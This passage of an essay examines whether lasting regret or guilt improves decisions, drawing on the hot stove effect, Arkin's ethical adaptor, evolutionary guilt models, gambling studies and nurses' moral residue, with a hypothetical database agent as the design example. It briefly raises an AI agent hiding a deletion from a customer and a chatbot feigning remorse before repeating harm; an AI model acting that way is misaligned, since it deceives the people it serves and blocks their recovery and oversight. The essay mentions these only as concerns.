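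The hot stove effect is not always a design mistake, because any policy that protects agents from bad actions will lead some of them to give up good ones. Denrell points out that it isn't sensible to keep trying an option a fixed number of times once it looks much worse than the others. Denrell and March found that learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely, or recall their experience less reliably, suffer less from the bias but also stay longer with options that really are poor. If the database agent waited for twenty restarts before judging, the chance of giving up wrongly at that point would fall to about 4%. But if restarts destroyed work half the time, it would cause about ten losses before stopping, whereas under the hasty rule it would usually stop after one. Waiting that long is reasonable when a loss costs $200, but would be absurd when each loss is a customer archive costing $100,000.

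The finding about unreliable recall modestly supports letting a trace fade. An agent that forgets an early loss will try the action again and may learn that the first loss was bad luck. But it may also repeat the harm, so forgetting is a crude way to get evidence that the company could often get with less risk.

### Getting the missing evidence

The easiest source of evidence is information about options the agent didn't take. Suppose the first restart destroyed work and the agent stopped restarting the job, but it can see what happens when staff restart it by hand. After the agent has watched nineteen of these, its count covers twenty restarts, and there is an 88% chance that the observed rate of destroyed work is back at 20% or lower. Similarly, when the agent doubts whether a table is safe to delete, it can mark the table, leave it in place for a year, and check whether anybody opened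 it. The company can then count needless refusals, and the only extra resource needed is some disk space. This doesn't work for every action. If an agent decides not to send a message, it can't find out later how the recipient would have replied.

Scheduled retesting is more expensive but works for more actions. Three months after an agent gives up on restarts, the company could have it perform twenty new ones and judge by those alone. The worthwhile action would fail this retest about 4% of the time, so the share of agents that gave up in the first four uses and never resumed would drop from 34% to about 1.5%. If restarts actually destroy someone's work half the time, the retest would destroy ten people's work, at a net cost of $1,200, which is a good reason to run it on a copy of the system. Retesting can't help an agent whose fixed regret exceeds the benefit of acting.

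Pooling records can help a company that runs many copies of an agent, but the result depends heavily on what the copies pool. If 25 copies each perform four restarts and combine their counts, they have 100 restarts, and the chance that the combined rate of loss exceeds 20% is less than one in a thousand. Suppose instead that each copy stops at its first loss or after four restarts, then reports the rate it observed. Over a large fleet, the average of those reports is 19%, almost enough to rule out the action. Dividing all the losses by all the restarts gives the correct rate, 10%. The average of reports is too high because a copy that stopped after one unlucky restart counts as much as a copy that completed four. The copies should therefore share counts, including those of restarts that caused no loss. An incident register omits these by design, so an agent that learned about restarts only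 from the register would conclude that every restart causes a loss.

The asymmetry that traps a single learner can also affect the valuation a group reaches by sharing opinions, as in online reviews. Denrell explains that customers avoid badly reviewed products, so few people remain to write the better reviews that would correct the score. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this a "collective hot stove effect".

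One alarming memory can do more damage than a biased average. Suppose 25 copies of an agent share a memory file, each treats any loss in the file as its own, and each restart of a job has a 10% chance of destroying somebody's work. The chance that at least one copy causes a loss on its first restart is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%, and all 25 would then stop restarting jobs at once. With separate memories, about 16 of the 25 would still have been restarting jobs after four uses each, and their results could have corrected the others. Sharing the memory therefore prevents the copies from gathering the evidence that would show how often restarts cause losses. A vivid account of the loss seems more likely to have this effect than a line in a table of counts, though the arithmetic depends only on how strongly each copy reacts.

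*Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions* contains a more general version of this result. In its model, people are more likely to try popular options but don't assume they are better. If most of the group comes to dislike the best option by chance, hardly anybody tries it again, and the whole group keeps believing that a worse option is the best. The same thing could happen in a fleet of agents that load their instructions from what the other copies usually do.

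Social influence can also correct a learned bias against a risky option, if the influence is weak enough. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) studied a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average. Their model describes a learner by α, how far the latest result moves an estimate, and β, how strictly the learner picks whatever currently looks best. When α(β + 1) is greater than 2, a learner working alone comes to prefer the safe option, although it pays less. With α = 0.5 and β = 7, the value is 4, and the learner gets stuck choosing the safe option and disliking the risky one, a state Toyokawa and Gaissmaier call a "dead end". With α = 0.1 and the same β, the value is 0.8, and the learner does well, given enough time.

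In their simulations, learners who gave some weight to the choices of others often got out of this state. They could see what others chose but not what others earned. Even when only a minority still took the risky option, that was enough to get some learners to try it again, and the new results then led them out of the state. With very heavy copying, the group could instead get stuck on whichever option it happened to start with. The researchers then ran an online experiment with 585 people, 185 of them alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. People in groups gave the choices of others a weight of between 4% and 18%. In simulations fitted to their behaviour, learners took more worthwhile risks in groups than alone. They also chose the risky option somewhat more often when it was the worse one, though this effect was smaller.

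For a company with 25 copies of an agent, this suggests keeping some of their memories separate. A copy that has just destroyed someone's work could see that twenty others still restart the job, but those twenty would not have to read its account of the loss before their next restart.

### The ethical adaptor

Arkin and Ulam's "ethical adaptor" of 2009 takes almost the opposite approach, deliberately shutting options off after a harm and keeping them off. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes how it fits into the software of a simulated military robot. A component called the ethical governor examines each lethal action before the robot carries it out and estimates how much unintended damage a strike will do. In one simulation, the governor stops a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as protected cultural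 property.

The adaptor comes in after the strike. The robot assesses the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground, and compares this with the estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a variable called guilt. Criticism from operators can raise it as well. Arkin and colleagues state plainly that the word refers to the variable and that the robot experiences nothing. The amount added is

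Guilt = *a*(β − θ)

where β is the power of the event to induce guilt, θ is a threshold that the designers set for each robot before the mission, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the learning model above.) The formula comes from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who used a version of it for the probability that a person feels guilty. Arkin and colleagues turned it into an amount.

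The adaptor calculates β by adding up four kinds of damage, each with its own weight. Any friendly casualty has infinite weight, so a single one produces maximum guilt. Each civilian casualty has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows have a weight of 50, and excess damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25. Each of these last two weights is multiplied by how badly the robot misjudged that kind of damage. Operators can also add a constant.

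In the test scenario, an unmanned helicopter patrols two zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit in the first zone, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops nearby then discover that the bomb killed two civilians, and the robot sees that it badly damaged a building. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the calculation leaves θ out:

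0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum guilt is 100. Each class of weapon has its own limit, with the lowest for the most destructive class. The helicopter's guilt of 57.75 is above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second zone, the helicopter uses its missiles, kills more civilians than it predicted, and reaches the maximum. It loses all its weapons and can only do work such as reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission. The weapons stay off until a review after the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and accepts responsibility for doing so.

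Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and limits in this scenario are arbitrary, and they offer the prototype only as a proof of concept. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism runs, but not whether 57.75 is the right amount of guilt for two deaths. The deaths themselves contribute 1.5 points, and the rest comes from how far the damage exceeded what the mission allowed.

The discount for important missions is harder to defend because it counts the target's importance twice. A more important target already raises the number of civilian casualties that the robot may cause without excess guilt, and the discount then reduces the guilt for the excess as well. With *a* at 0.5, the same strike produces 38.5 points, so it would take three such strikes to reach 100 instead of two. A commander would understandably want this, since disarming a robot is a greater setback when the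 mission matters more.

The prototype also learns nothing from its regret. The robot underestimated the damage from its first strike, but the adaptor only takes away the bombs, so the helicopter enters the second zone with smaller weapons and the same faulty way of estimating damage. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after the mission to examine what had caused the guilt and perhaps add new prohibitions to the governor, but they had not implemented it.

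The adaptor is still useful because it makes a robot less destructive when its predictions keep turning out wrong, even before anyone knows why. Arkin and colleagues consider this better than having no such mechanism. For a weapon that seems right, because missing a target after a needless lockout is less serious than the civilian deaths that may result from failing to lock the weapon. The hot stove effect is tolerable here if the review takes place, since reviewers can then discover that the robot was merely unlucky. Without a review, a company would have to either leave the weapons off for good or reset the variable without having learned anything.

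The database agent could have a similar mechanism without any mention of guilt. It would lose permission to delete tables after one unexpected loss and permission to change them after a second, but it could still read them and write reports. An engineer would have to review the case within, say, a week.

### Guilt in populations of simple agents

An agent's regret might also benefit it by changing how others treat it. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han tested this idea in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Journal of the Royal Society Interface, 2025), using populations of very simple software agents that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by a larger amount, *b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only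 one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but over ten rounds two steady cooperators earn 10 each and two steady defectors earn 0.

Guilt in this model is a counter that goes up when an agent defects, and bringing it back down takes a penalty of γ off the agent's score. Some agents never feel guilt, and either always cooperate or always defect. Others accept the penalty after their first defection, and then either switch to cooperation or go on defecting and accepting the penalty. Agents with what the paper calls social guilt first check whether the partner feels guilty too, which takes γₛ off their score, and accept the penalty for their own defection only if the partner feels guilty. That makes six strategies in all. Agents tend to copy the strategies of others that score well, so those strategies spread.

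The most important of the six defects at first, pays for it if the partner is also sorry, and cooperates from then on. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, this strategy has the advantage over constant defectors if

γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

where Ω is the number of rounds. With ten rounds and the payoffs above, the condition is γ + 11γₛ < 9. The right-hand side is what two such agents gain from nine rounds of cooperation after they have made up. On the left, they pay for guilt once. The factor of 11 comes from one check on a fellow penitent and ten on a defector who never repents.

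The guilt penalty γ must also be large enough. If it is less than about *c*, the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating, then agents that feel guilty and keep defecting do better than those that reform. When a check lowers payoff by 0.1, any γ between about 1 and 7.9 meets both conditions. When a check lowers payoff by 0.5, the upper limit falls to 3.5, and when it lowers payoff by more than roughly 0.7, no value of γ meets both conditions.

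Even under these conditions, agents with social guilt can lose ground to agents that feel guilty regardless of their partner, because checking lowers an agent's payoff. Constant defectors then exploit the agents that don't check and take over, until agents with social guilt displace the defectors and the cycle starts again. In these fully mixed populations, guilt without checking died out. Cooperation was highest when checking lowered payoffs only slightly and guilt lowered them about as much as cooperating did, so stronger guilt did not always increase cooperation.

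Guilt did better when agents met only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues put 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. When the benefit of cooperation was low (*b* = 2) and checking reduced payoffs only slightly, social guilt dominated as long as guilt itself reduced an agent's payoff by about 1 to 8, because penitent agents formed clusters and mostly met each other. In networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had very many connections, guilt without checking also became common if the benefit was high (*b* = 4). On the grid, the same high benefit often favoured agents that always cooperated and never felt guilt. Guilt is useful to an agent that starts by defecting, but less so where agents that cooperate from the start can compete successfully.

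These simulations are an imperfect match for an agent that deleted a customer's records. Cimpeanu and colleagues left out unintended mistakes, so every harm in their model is a deliberate defection, unlike the harm done by Williams's lorry driver or the deletion of archive_07. The guilt they model also ends once the agent has taken a penalty and changed its behaviour, whereas Mopgar's life story never resets. The result therefore supports a temporary penalty better than a lasting one. Social guilt would also be a strange policy toward customers, because the agent would regret losing an archive only if the customer was sorry for something too.

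It is also difficult to draw conclusions about emotion from models of behaviour. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, an earlier evolutionary study of guilt and apology, acknowledges that games of this kind cannot represent how an actor feels. It relies on human psychology instead, arguing that if evolution favours a certain behaviour, and guilt causes that behaviour in people, then evolution should favour guilt. Psychologists distinguish guilt from shame here because guilt tends to move people to repair the damage and shame to hide. The link from guilt to behaviour is missing for software, since a developer can program the repairs directly.

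Such simulations can show that guilt can survive among selfish agents even when it makes them give up points, and which penalties and networks allow this. They can't show that real agents meet those conditions. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who has also modelled the evolution of guilt, calls the work an exploration of possibilities and warns against drawing strong conclusions from one study. She also objects that guilt works in the model because the agent really gives up points and its partner can find out whether it has, whereas a chatbot loses almost nothing by apologising. She worries that a badly aligned chatbot could feign remorse and then do the same thing again, and asks what an AI could verifiably lose, apart from money. A suspended permission might qualify, since the company can show a customer that the agent can no longer delete tables.

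## Laboratory studies of regret, guilt and shame in people

Nearly everyone feels regret, so it is hard to test whether people without it make worse decisions. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, seems to take the feeling away. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared five patients with this damage to 18 healthy people and to three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

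All the participants played a gambling game. On each trial, a player chose between two wheels, each divided into two sectors. Depending on the sector, the player could win or lose 50 or 200 French francs, and the sector's size showed how likely that outcome was. In some blocks of trials, only the chosen wheel spun. In others, both spun, so the player also learned what the other wheel would have paid. Players then rated how they felt, from extremely sad to extremely happy.

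Healthy players who lost 50 francs were very unhappy if the other wheel had won 200, but almost indifferent if it had lost 200. Even a win of 50 made them unhappy when the other wheel had won more. The patients with orbitofrontal damage liked winning and disliked losing, but the other wheel's result did not affect how they felt. The three patients with damage elsewhere reported regret much as healthy people did.

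The healthy players finished 367 francs ahead on average, while the patients without regret finished 110 behind. Most of the healthy players' winnings, 297 francs, came from the blocks in which both wheels spun. They could already see the odds on the screen, so seeing the second wheel probably helped by making them feel what they had missed. In the model Camille and colleagues fitted to the choices, both groups favoured the wheel with the higher expected value, but only the healthy players also avoided the wheel that might cause them more regret.

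That habit can lower a player's average winnings with some pairs of wheels. The model measures regret as the gap between the chosen wheel's worse result and the other wheel's better one, regardless of how likely either result is. For healthy players, avoiding 100 francs of regret counted for about as much as 31 francs of expected winnings. Suppose wheel A has a 20% chance of winning 200 francs and otherwise loses 50, so it pays nothing on average. Wheel B has an 80% chance of winning 50 francs and otherwise loses 50, so it pays 30 on average. A player who picks B could lose 50 francs while A wins 200, a gap of 250, whereas the gap for a player who picks A is at most 100. The difference of 150 francs counts for about 46 francs of expected winnings, more than B's advantage of 30, so a player with the healthy group's weights would tend to pick A, the worse wheel.

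The study also included only five patients, and their injuries may have affected more than regret. Scientific American's *Brain Region Tied to Regret Identified* describes a later brain-imaging experiment by Coricelli and colleagues that also tied regret to this region. That makes it more likely that the patients lacked the feeling, but doesn't show that they lost money because they lacked it.

### Bodily alarms and what players knew

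The neurologist Antonio Damasio had already proposed that feelings guide choices more generally. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, experience attaches bodily feelings to the expected results of an action, and when a person considers a harmful action again, the feeling works as an alarm. Designers of some language-model agents now cite this hypothesis.

Damasio's group tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card wins $100 in play money in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Ten cards from a $100 deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250 on average, while ten from a $50 deck win $500 and lose $250. Nobody tells the players that drawing from the $100 decks loses money overall.

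In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group interrupted the game to ask players what they knew and measured their sweating. Healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat slightly more when about to draw from a bad one, before they could explain the difference. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region Camille and colleagues studied, showed no such rise in sweating. They kept choosing badly, several of them even after working out which decks were bad.

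The 1997 study asked very open questions, such as asking players to tell all they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave these questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a much more detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students given the questionnaire could identify a deck that had paid well so far. Nearly all who were choosing well could also give figures that justified their choice. If anything, they knew more than their choices showed. Maia and McClelland, who did not measure sweating, concluded that good play can be explained without unconscious feelings, though they accepted that such feelings might still contribute.

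They also doubted that the sweating was a warning. In the original game, the bad decks have the largest wins and losses. When another team, Tomb and colleagues, gave the good decks the largest wins and losses instead, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks and still preferred them. A signal that responds to the size of the stakes would be a poor guide for the database agent, because it would occur before any large deletion, however safe.

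In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that the hypothesis doesn't require players to be ignorant. It holds that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people act on what they know. Bechara and colleagues also said that their main evidence came from patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. Dunn and Lawrence, however, describe the hypothesis in a critical review as resting largely on the Iowa task.

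The patients who knew which decks were bad and drew from them anyway suggest that a lesson isn't always enough to change behavior. A language-model agent can fail in the same way by loading a rule about backups and then ignoring it.

Maia and McClelland attribute the patients' failure to habit. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, of $1,250. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with this kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. They seem to have trouble giving up something that used to work. The database agent had a similar history of success, with forty successful clean-ups before it deleted archive_07. Bechara and colleagues answer that giving up a habit requires a stop signal, which is itself emotional. They add that the patients do leave a bad deck after a loss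 but return to it sooner than healthy players, apparently because they rely on the latest result and neglect earlier ones.

This is some evidence that a trace should last longer than a single card draw. But a running total for each deck would last just as long, and a script that blocks deletion until the backup has been restored would stop a habit without requiring any emotion. An agent's designer can supply both, although the Iowa patients could use neither.

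Bechara and colleagues also acknowledge that emotions can lead to bad decisions, and that on some tasks patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people. The Iowa game favours people who react emotionally to losses because the decks with the largest losses are also the worst overall. If a good deck produced an unlucky card, the same reaction could keep a player away from that deck, as in the hot stove effect.

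### Guilt about an act and shame about oneself

Psychologists who study harm to others usually distinguish guilt about a particular act ("I did something bad") from shame about the whole person ("I am a bad person"), as *When style meets strategy* (2026) puts it. People tend to connect guilt with something they could change and shame with something fixed. Many psychologists now think guilt and shame overlap and depend heavily on the situation.

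A designer could write either kind into an agent's memory. The agent could work out what to check next time from "I deleted a table without testing its backup." "I am an agent that destroys what people give me" is too general for that, and could make the agent hesitate over harmless work such as writing a report.

The best-known evidence that the difference between guilt and shame matters comes from a study of jail inmates, *Two Faces of Shame* (2014). June Tangney and colleagues assessed 476 inmates soon after they arrived, measuring how prone each was to guilt, to shame and to blaming others. They interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446. Inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that first year. Proneness to shame had no such overall link to reoffending, apparently because two opposing effects offset each other. Inmates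 prone to shame were more likely to blame others, which was associated with more reoffending, but once the researchers accounted for blame, shame was associated with less reoffending. This pattern came mainly from the questions about wanting to hide.

Wanting to hide could therefore help or harm, depending on what else a person does. In an AI agent, it would nearly always be harmful. For example, an agent that hides a deletion keeps the customer from learning about the loss while there may still be time to recover the data.

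In other research, findings are mostly consistent for guilt but mixed for shame. *The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (2016), a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found that both emotions were associated with less delinquency, with correlations of −0.278 for guilt and −0.130 for shame. Guilt therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in delinquency between people, and shame for less than 2%. In a thesis on 97 adolescent offenders, Spice found that guilt was associated with less reoffending and shame with more, and that guilt improved predictions that already used established risk factors. In another thesis, Lall (2023) found that both emotions added to the risk of reoffending among certain offenders, even though guilt was also associated with taking responsibility.

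Shame also has defenders. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* points to a concession by Tangney and her colleague Jeffrey Stuewig, who wrote that for offenders some shame is better than no self-critical emotion at all. The paper questions why shame would be connected to moral sensitivity in prisoners but not in everyone else.

None of these correlations shows that guilt prevented a crime, because people who feel guilt easily may also be more patient or have more to lose. Tangney and colleagues also measured how readily inmates felt guilt in general, not how much guilt they still felt about the crime that put them in jail. Someone prone to guilt might refrain from a theft because they imagine how they would feel afterwards, even if they no longer feel bad about a previous theft.

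Guilt about a particular offence is closer to what Mopgar wants to build into agents, but researchers have studied it much less. Mottershead, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for studies of violent offenders' shame or guilt about their own crimes and found nine papers. They reported that these feelings were common in this group and called for better ways of measuring them.

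### Guilt that grows with time

Unpleasant feelings about the past usually fade faster than pleasant ones, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. Guilt may be an exception. Buzzo, Cardenas Egusquiza and Berntsen (2026), in *Guilt Endures While Anger Fades*, ran two studies at Aarhus University with at least 289 people in each. People felt worse when recalling wrongs they had done than they had felt at the time, while their feelings about being wronged had faded as usual. Memories of doing wrong typically involved guilt and shame, and memories of being wronged typically involved anger.

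Guilt might grow, or seem to grow, for ordinary reasons. A person may learn only later how much damage they did, as the database agent's company did when the customer complained four weeks after the deletion. People asked to remember a wrong may also think of one that still bothers them. And studies of fading feelings often rely on people's memory of how they felt at the time, so someone who now sees an act as shameful could misremember how little it troubled them then.

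If guilt does grow by itself over time, it is a bad measure of risk, because an accident is no stronger evidence five years later than on the day it happened. An agent whose penalty for deleting tables rose every month would become more cautious without having learned anything. It would also become less and less likely to try another deletion and find out that the penalty was too high.

People don't seem to conveniently forget their unethical acts. *Do We Really Forget Our Moral Transgressions?* (Messina, Buzzo and Berntsen, 2026) found no sign of such forgetting in five studies of how easily people could recall these acts. Maryam Kouchaki and a colleague had argued that people do forget them, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster*. The two results may be partly compatible, since a memory can become less vivid and still be easy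 to recall. In *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed*, people rated memories of their wrong acts as less vivid than memories of their right ones.

Even when people remember a past wrong, it may not affect what they plan. *Morality across time* (Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen, 2026) reports three further studies from Aarhus in which the future events that people imagined had less moral content than their memories. The imagined events also included more occasions on which people themselves did something right.

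Memories of being wronged can become less emotional without losing detail. *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings* (Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) compared the view that victims who forgive lose some detail of the event as well as some of the feeling with the view that only the feeling weakens. The evidence supports the second view, according to *Memories of forgiven wrongs* (Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues, 2026). Victims remember forgiven wrongs with less emotion than unforgiven ones, but in as much detail. A wrongdoer's guilt may behave differently, but the findings count against the worry that an agent must keep its regret at full strength to remember what it did.

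### A signal at the moment of choice

The gambling studies best support regret that is brief and concerns the choice at hand. In the wheel game, players felt regret seconds after one spin and could use it on the next. In the Iowa game, the sweating came in the five seconds before a player drew a card and was stronger for some decks than for others. A comparable signal for the database agent would be a warning that appears when it is about to delete an untested table and goes away once the backup has been restored. By contrast, Mopgar's life story is present in every prompt, whatever the agent is doing, and Arkin's ethical adaptor keeps a weapon disabled for the rest of the mission.

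Both games lasted less than a day, and the players lost small sums or play money. Neither game examined how people do their jobs after injuring someone. The Aarhus studies covered lasting feelings about real wrongs, but they compared how people felt, not how well they later made choices.

A version of the Iowa game could directly test whether a lasting trace of a loss improves decisions. Once every player can name the good decks, the experimenter would remind half of them of their largest loss before each card, and later make one of the bad decks profitable without telling the players. If the trace helps, the reminded players should draw fewer cards from the bad decks than the others before the change, and find the newly profitable deck at least as quickly after it.

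## Surveys and interviews on moral residue among nurses

Unlike a participant in a gambling study, a nurse who has helped to prolong a dying patient's treatment against her own judgement is back on the ward the next morning, where her next patient may pose the same problem. Researchers have studied the lasting effects of such experiences on nurses for about forty years. They know a fair amount about exhaustion and plans to resign, but much less about whether the nurses' later decisions get better or worse.

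### From moral distress to the crescendo effect

Andrew Jameton described moral distress in 1984 and later noticed that it tended to linger after the situation ended. In 1993 he called this "reactive distress". According to Epstein and Delgado's *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, Webster and Baylis gave it its current name, moral residue, in 2000. They defined it as what each of us carries from times of moral distress in which we have "seriously compromised ourselves or allowed ourselves to be compromised".

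This definition concerns a person's own conduct. A nurse who holds down a confused old man while a colleague inserts a feeding tube may carry moral residue, but a nurse who only hears about it later would not. This makes moral residue closer to agent-regret than Jameton's original idea was, although the first nurse, unlike Williams's lorry driver, thought the act was wrong at the time.

Epstein and Hamric proposed in *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (2009) that moral residue builds up from one case to the next. Epstein and Delgado illustrate the idea with Mr. Jones, an 82-year-old nursing-home resident with dementia who kicks and punches his caregivers, three of whom have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are sure he needs some sedation, but his wife refuses it because of the side effects, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, don't grasp how bad things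 are. The nurses' distress rises as the weeks pass. When Mr. Jones has a stroke and goes to hospital, their distress drops sharply, but some remains because they still know that nobody listened to them.

The model therefore has two rising curves. Distress climbs steeply during each case and falls when the case ends. Residue, the level to which distress falls back, rises more slowly from case to case. When another violent patient arrives, the nurses start from that higher level and remember how powerless they were in the last case, a feeling Epstein and Delgado describe as "here we go again".

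Epstein and Hamric thought this build-up could end in three ways. Nurses may go numb and stop noticing moral problems. They may object more forcefully, for example by requesting an ethics consultation or writing their dissent in the patient's chart. Or they may burn out, and perhaps leave the job or the profession. Only objecting seems likely to help the next patient. Epstein and Delgado consider a consultation more productive than a note in the chart.

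The model allows so many outcomes that it is hard to refute. Rising distress over a nurse's career would fit it, but so would falling distress, if she has gone numb. Falling distress could also mean that she has learned to cope. *Moral distress in healthcare professionals working with motor neuron disease* notes that repeated exposure sometimes helps people handle hard cases without severe strain. To tell numbness from coping, a researcher would have to check whether the nurse still notices the problems that used to trouble her.

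Hamric (2012), in *Empirical Research on Moral Distress*, explains that the model came out of Epstein's interviews with nurses and doctors in newborn intensive care about infants whose treatment the hospital had decided to withdraw. Interviews like these give a good sense of how one case led to another, but they depend on memory. Like the guilt in the Aarhus studies, a nurse's residue might grow, or seem to grow, without any new case adding to it. Hamric acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the model directly.

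A good test of the model would have to measure how much distress remains between cases, because the model's predictions depend heavily on it. Suppose each case adds 10 points to a nurse's distress, and 30% of the total remains when the next case begins. She starts her second case at 3 points and her third at 3.9, and she never starts one above 4.3. If 80% remains, she starts her second case at 8 points and her third at 14.4, and approaches 40 after many cases. Both nurses go through a crescendo at first, but only the one who keeps 80% seems likely to reach a breaking point. The published curves have no numbers on them, so they could describe either nurse.

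### How researchers score moral distress

The standard questionnaire is now the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, or MMD-HP. Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues developed it in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*, using the combined data of 22 earlier studies and hundreds of causes that clinicians had written in or raised in consultations. It lists 27 situations, such as having to care for more patients than is safe, or continuing aggressive treatment because the family insists. Respondents rate how often each one happens, from 0 (never) to 4 (frequently), and how distressing it is, from 0 (none) to 4 (very distressing). Researchers multiply the two ratings for each situation and add up the products, so the total runs from 0 to 432.

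Epstein and colleagues analysed 653 completed surveys from two academic medical centres. Nurses averaged 112 points and doctors 96. People who were considering leaving their position averaged 168, compared with 94 for those who weren't, a gap of about one standard deviation. Scores were also higher among staff who rated their hospital's ethical climate lower.

These totals reveal little about moral residue, because the MMD-HP measures how much distress a job produces rather than what remains from a particular event. A nurse who once carried out a treatment she thought was cruel, and still thinks about it every day three years later, might rate that situation 1 for frequency and 4 for distress, which gives her 4 points out of 432. A colleague who meets all 27 situations now and then (2) and finds each of them moderately distressing (2) gets 108. Maunder, Heeney and colleagues (2023), in *The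 relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, treated scores of 0 to 5 as minimal and scores of 65 or more as high, so the first nurse's moral distress would count as minimal and her colleague's as high.

Repeating the questionnaire would not solve this problem. Suppose a nurse rates ten situations at 2 for distress and 1 (rare) for frequency, giving a total of 20. Then her hospital cuts staff, the same situations become common (3), and her total rises to 60. The increase looks like a crescendo, but each situation distresses her as much as before. Researchers could avoid this mistake by reporting frequency and distress separately.

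Hamric also noted that scores on the questionnaire's predecessor mix current distress with residue, and that nobody had developed a separate measure of residue. She was more hopeful about Wocial's "moral distress thermometer", on which people mark how distressed they have been over the past week and why. A nurse's weekly answers could show whether her distress returns to the same level after each case.

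Average moral distress scores are fairly low, though a few people may still be in serious distress. *Estimation of moral distress among nurses* combined 86 papers with 19,537 participants from 21 countries and found a mean of 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 10, though results varied widely between studies. In the survey of staff who care for people with motor neuron disease, 67% recognised moral distress in their own work, but most of those who had felt it in the previous two weeks called it mild or uncomfortable.

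### Moral distress, burnout and leaving

Maunder and colleagues came closer than most to following distress over time. They surveyed staff at a Toronto teaching hospital six times over fifteen months of the COVID-19 pandemic, from autumn 2020 to early 2022, but measured moral distress only once, among 213 people in the third survey, 46 of them nurses. Most staff without close patient contact scored near zero, so the main analysis covers the 151 who had close contact. Of the nurses, 61% had high scores, compared with 47% of other health professionals.

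People with more moral distress in spring 2021 were more exhausted nine months later (standardised coefficient, or beta, of 0.38) and more detached from their patients (beta of 0.34). A beta of 0.38 means that, of two people of the same age who were both nurses or both not, one whose distress was a standard deviation higher would on average be 0.38 standard deviations more exhausted.

But this detachment, or depersonalisation, also came before the distress. Each extra point of depersonalisation in autumn 2020, on a scale up to 30, raised the odds of being in a higher distress group the following spring by about 37%. Earlier exhaustion made no further difference. Maunder and colleagues suggest that burnout makes moral problems harder to bear and that the resulting distress adds to the burnout.

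The evidence for the second half of that circle, in which distress leads to later burnout, is weaker than it appears from the betas, because the models adjust for age and job but not for how burned out people already were. Suppose that depersonalisation in autumn 2020 correlated at 0.6 both with distress the next spring and with depersonalisation in early 2022. The spring distress and the later depersonalisation would correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, even if distress had no effect, and that is about the size of the published beta. Maunder and colleagues also warn that the distress they measured in spring may have lasted throughout the study, as moral residue, in which case the order of the measurements is little evidence of which came first.

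In the same surveys, depersonalisation does seem to have accumulated. Its average rose at every survey, from 4.80 in the first to 7.45 in the last, while exhaustion rose and fell roughly with the waves of infection. The increase may not reflect moral residue, however, since the pandemic wore people down in many other ways, and about a third of the participants had dropped out by the end.

Maunder and colleagues also asked whether people were considering leaving. Among those with minimal moral distress, 5% were considering leaving their job and none were considering leaving health care. One or the other was being considered by 35% of the medium group and 38% of the high group. Almost all of the increase was therefore between minimal and medium distress, which is not what one would expect if people left once growing distress became too much to bear.

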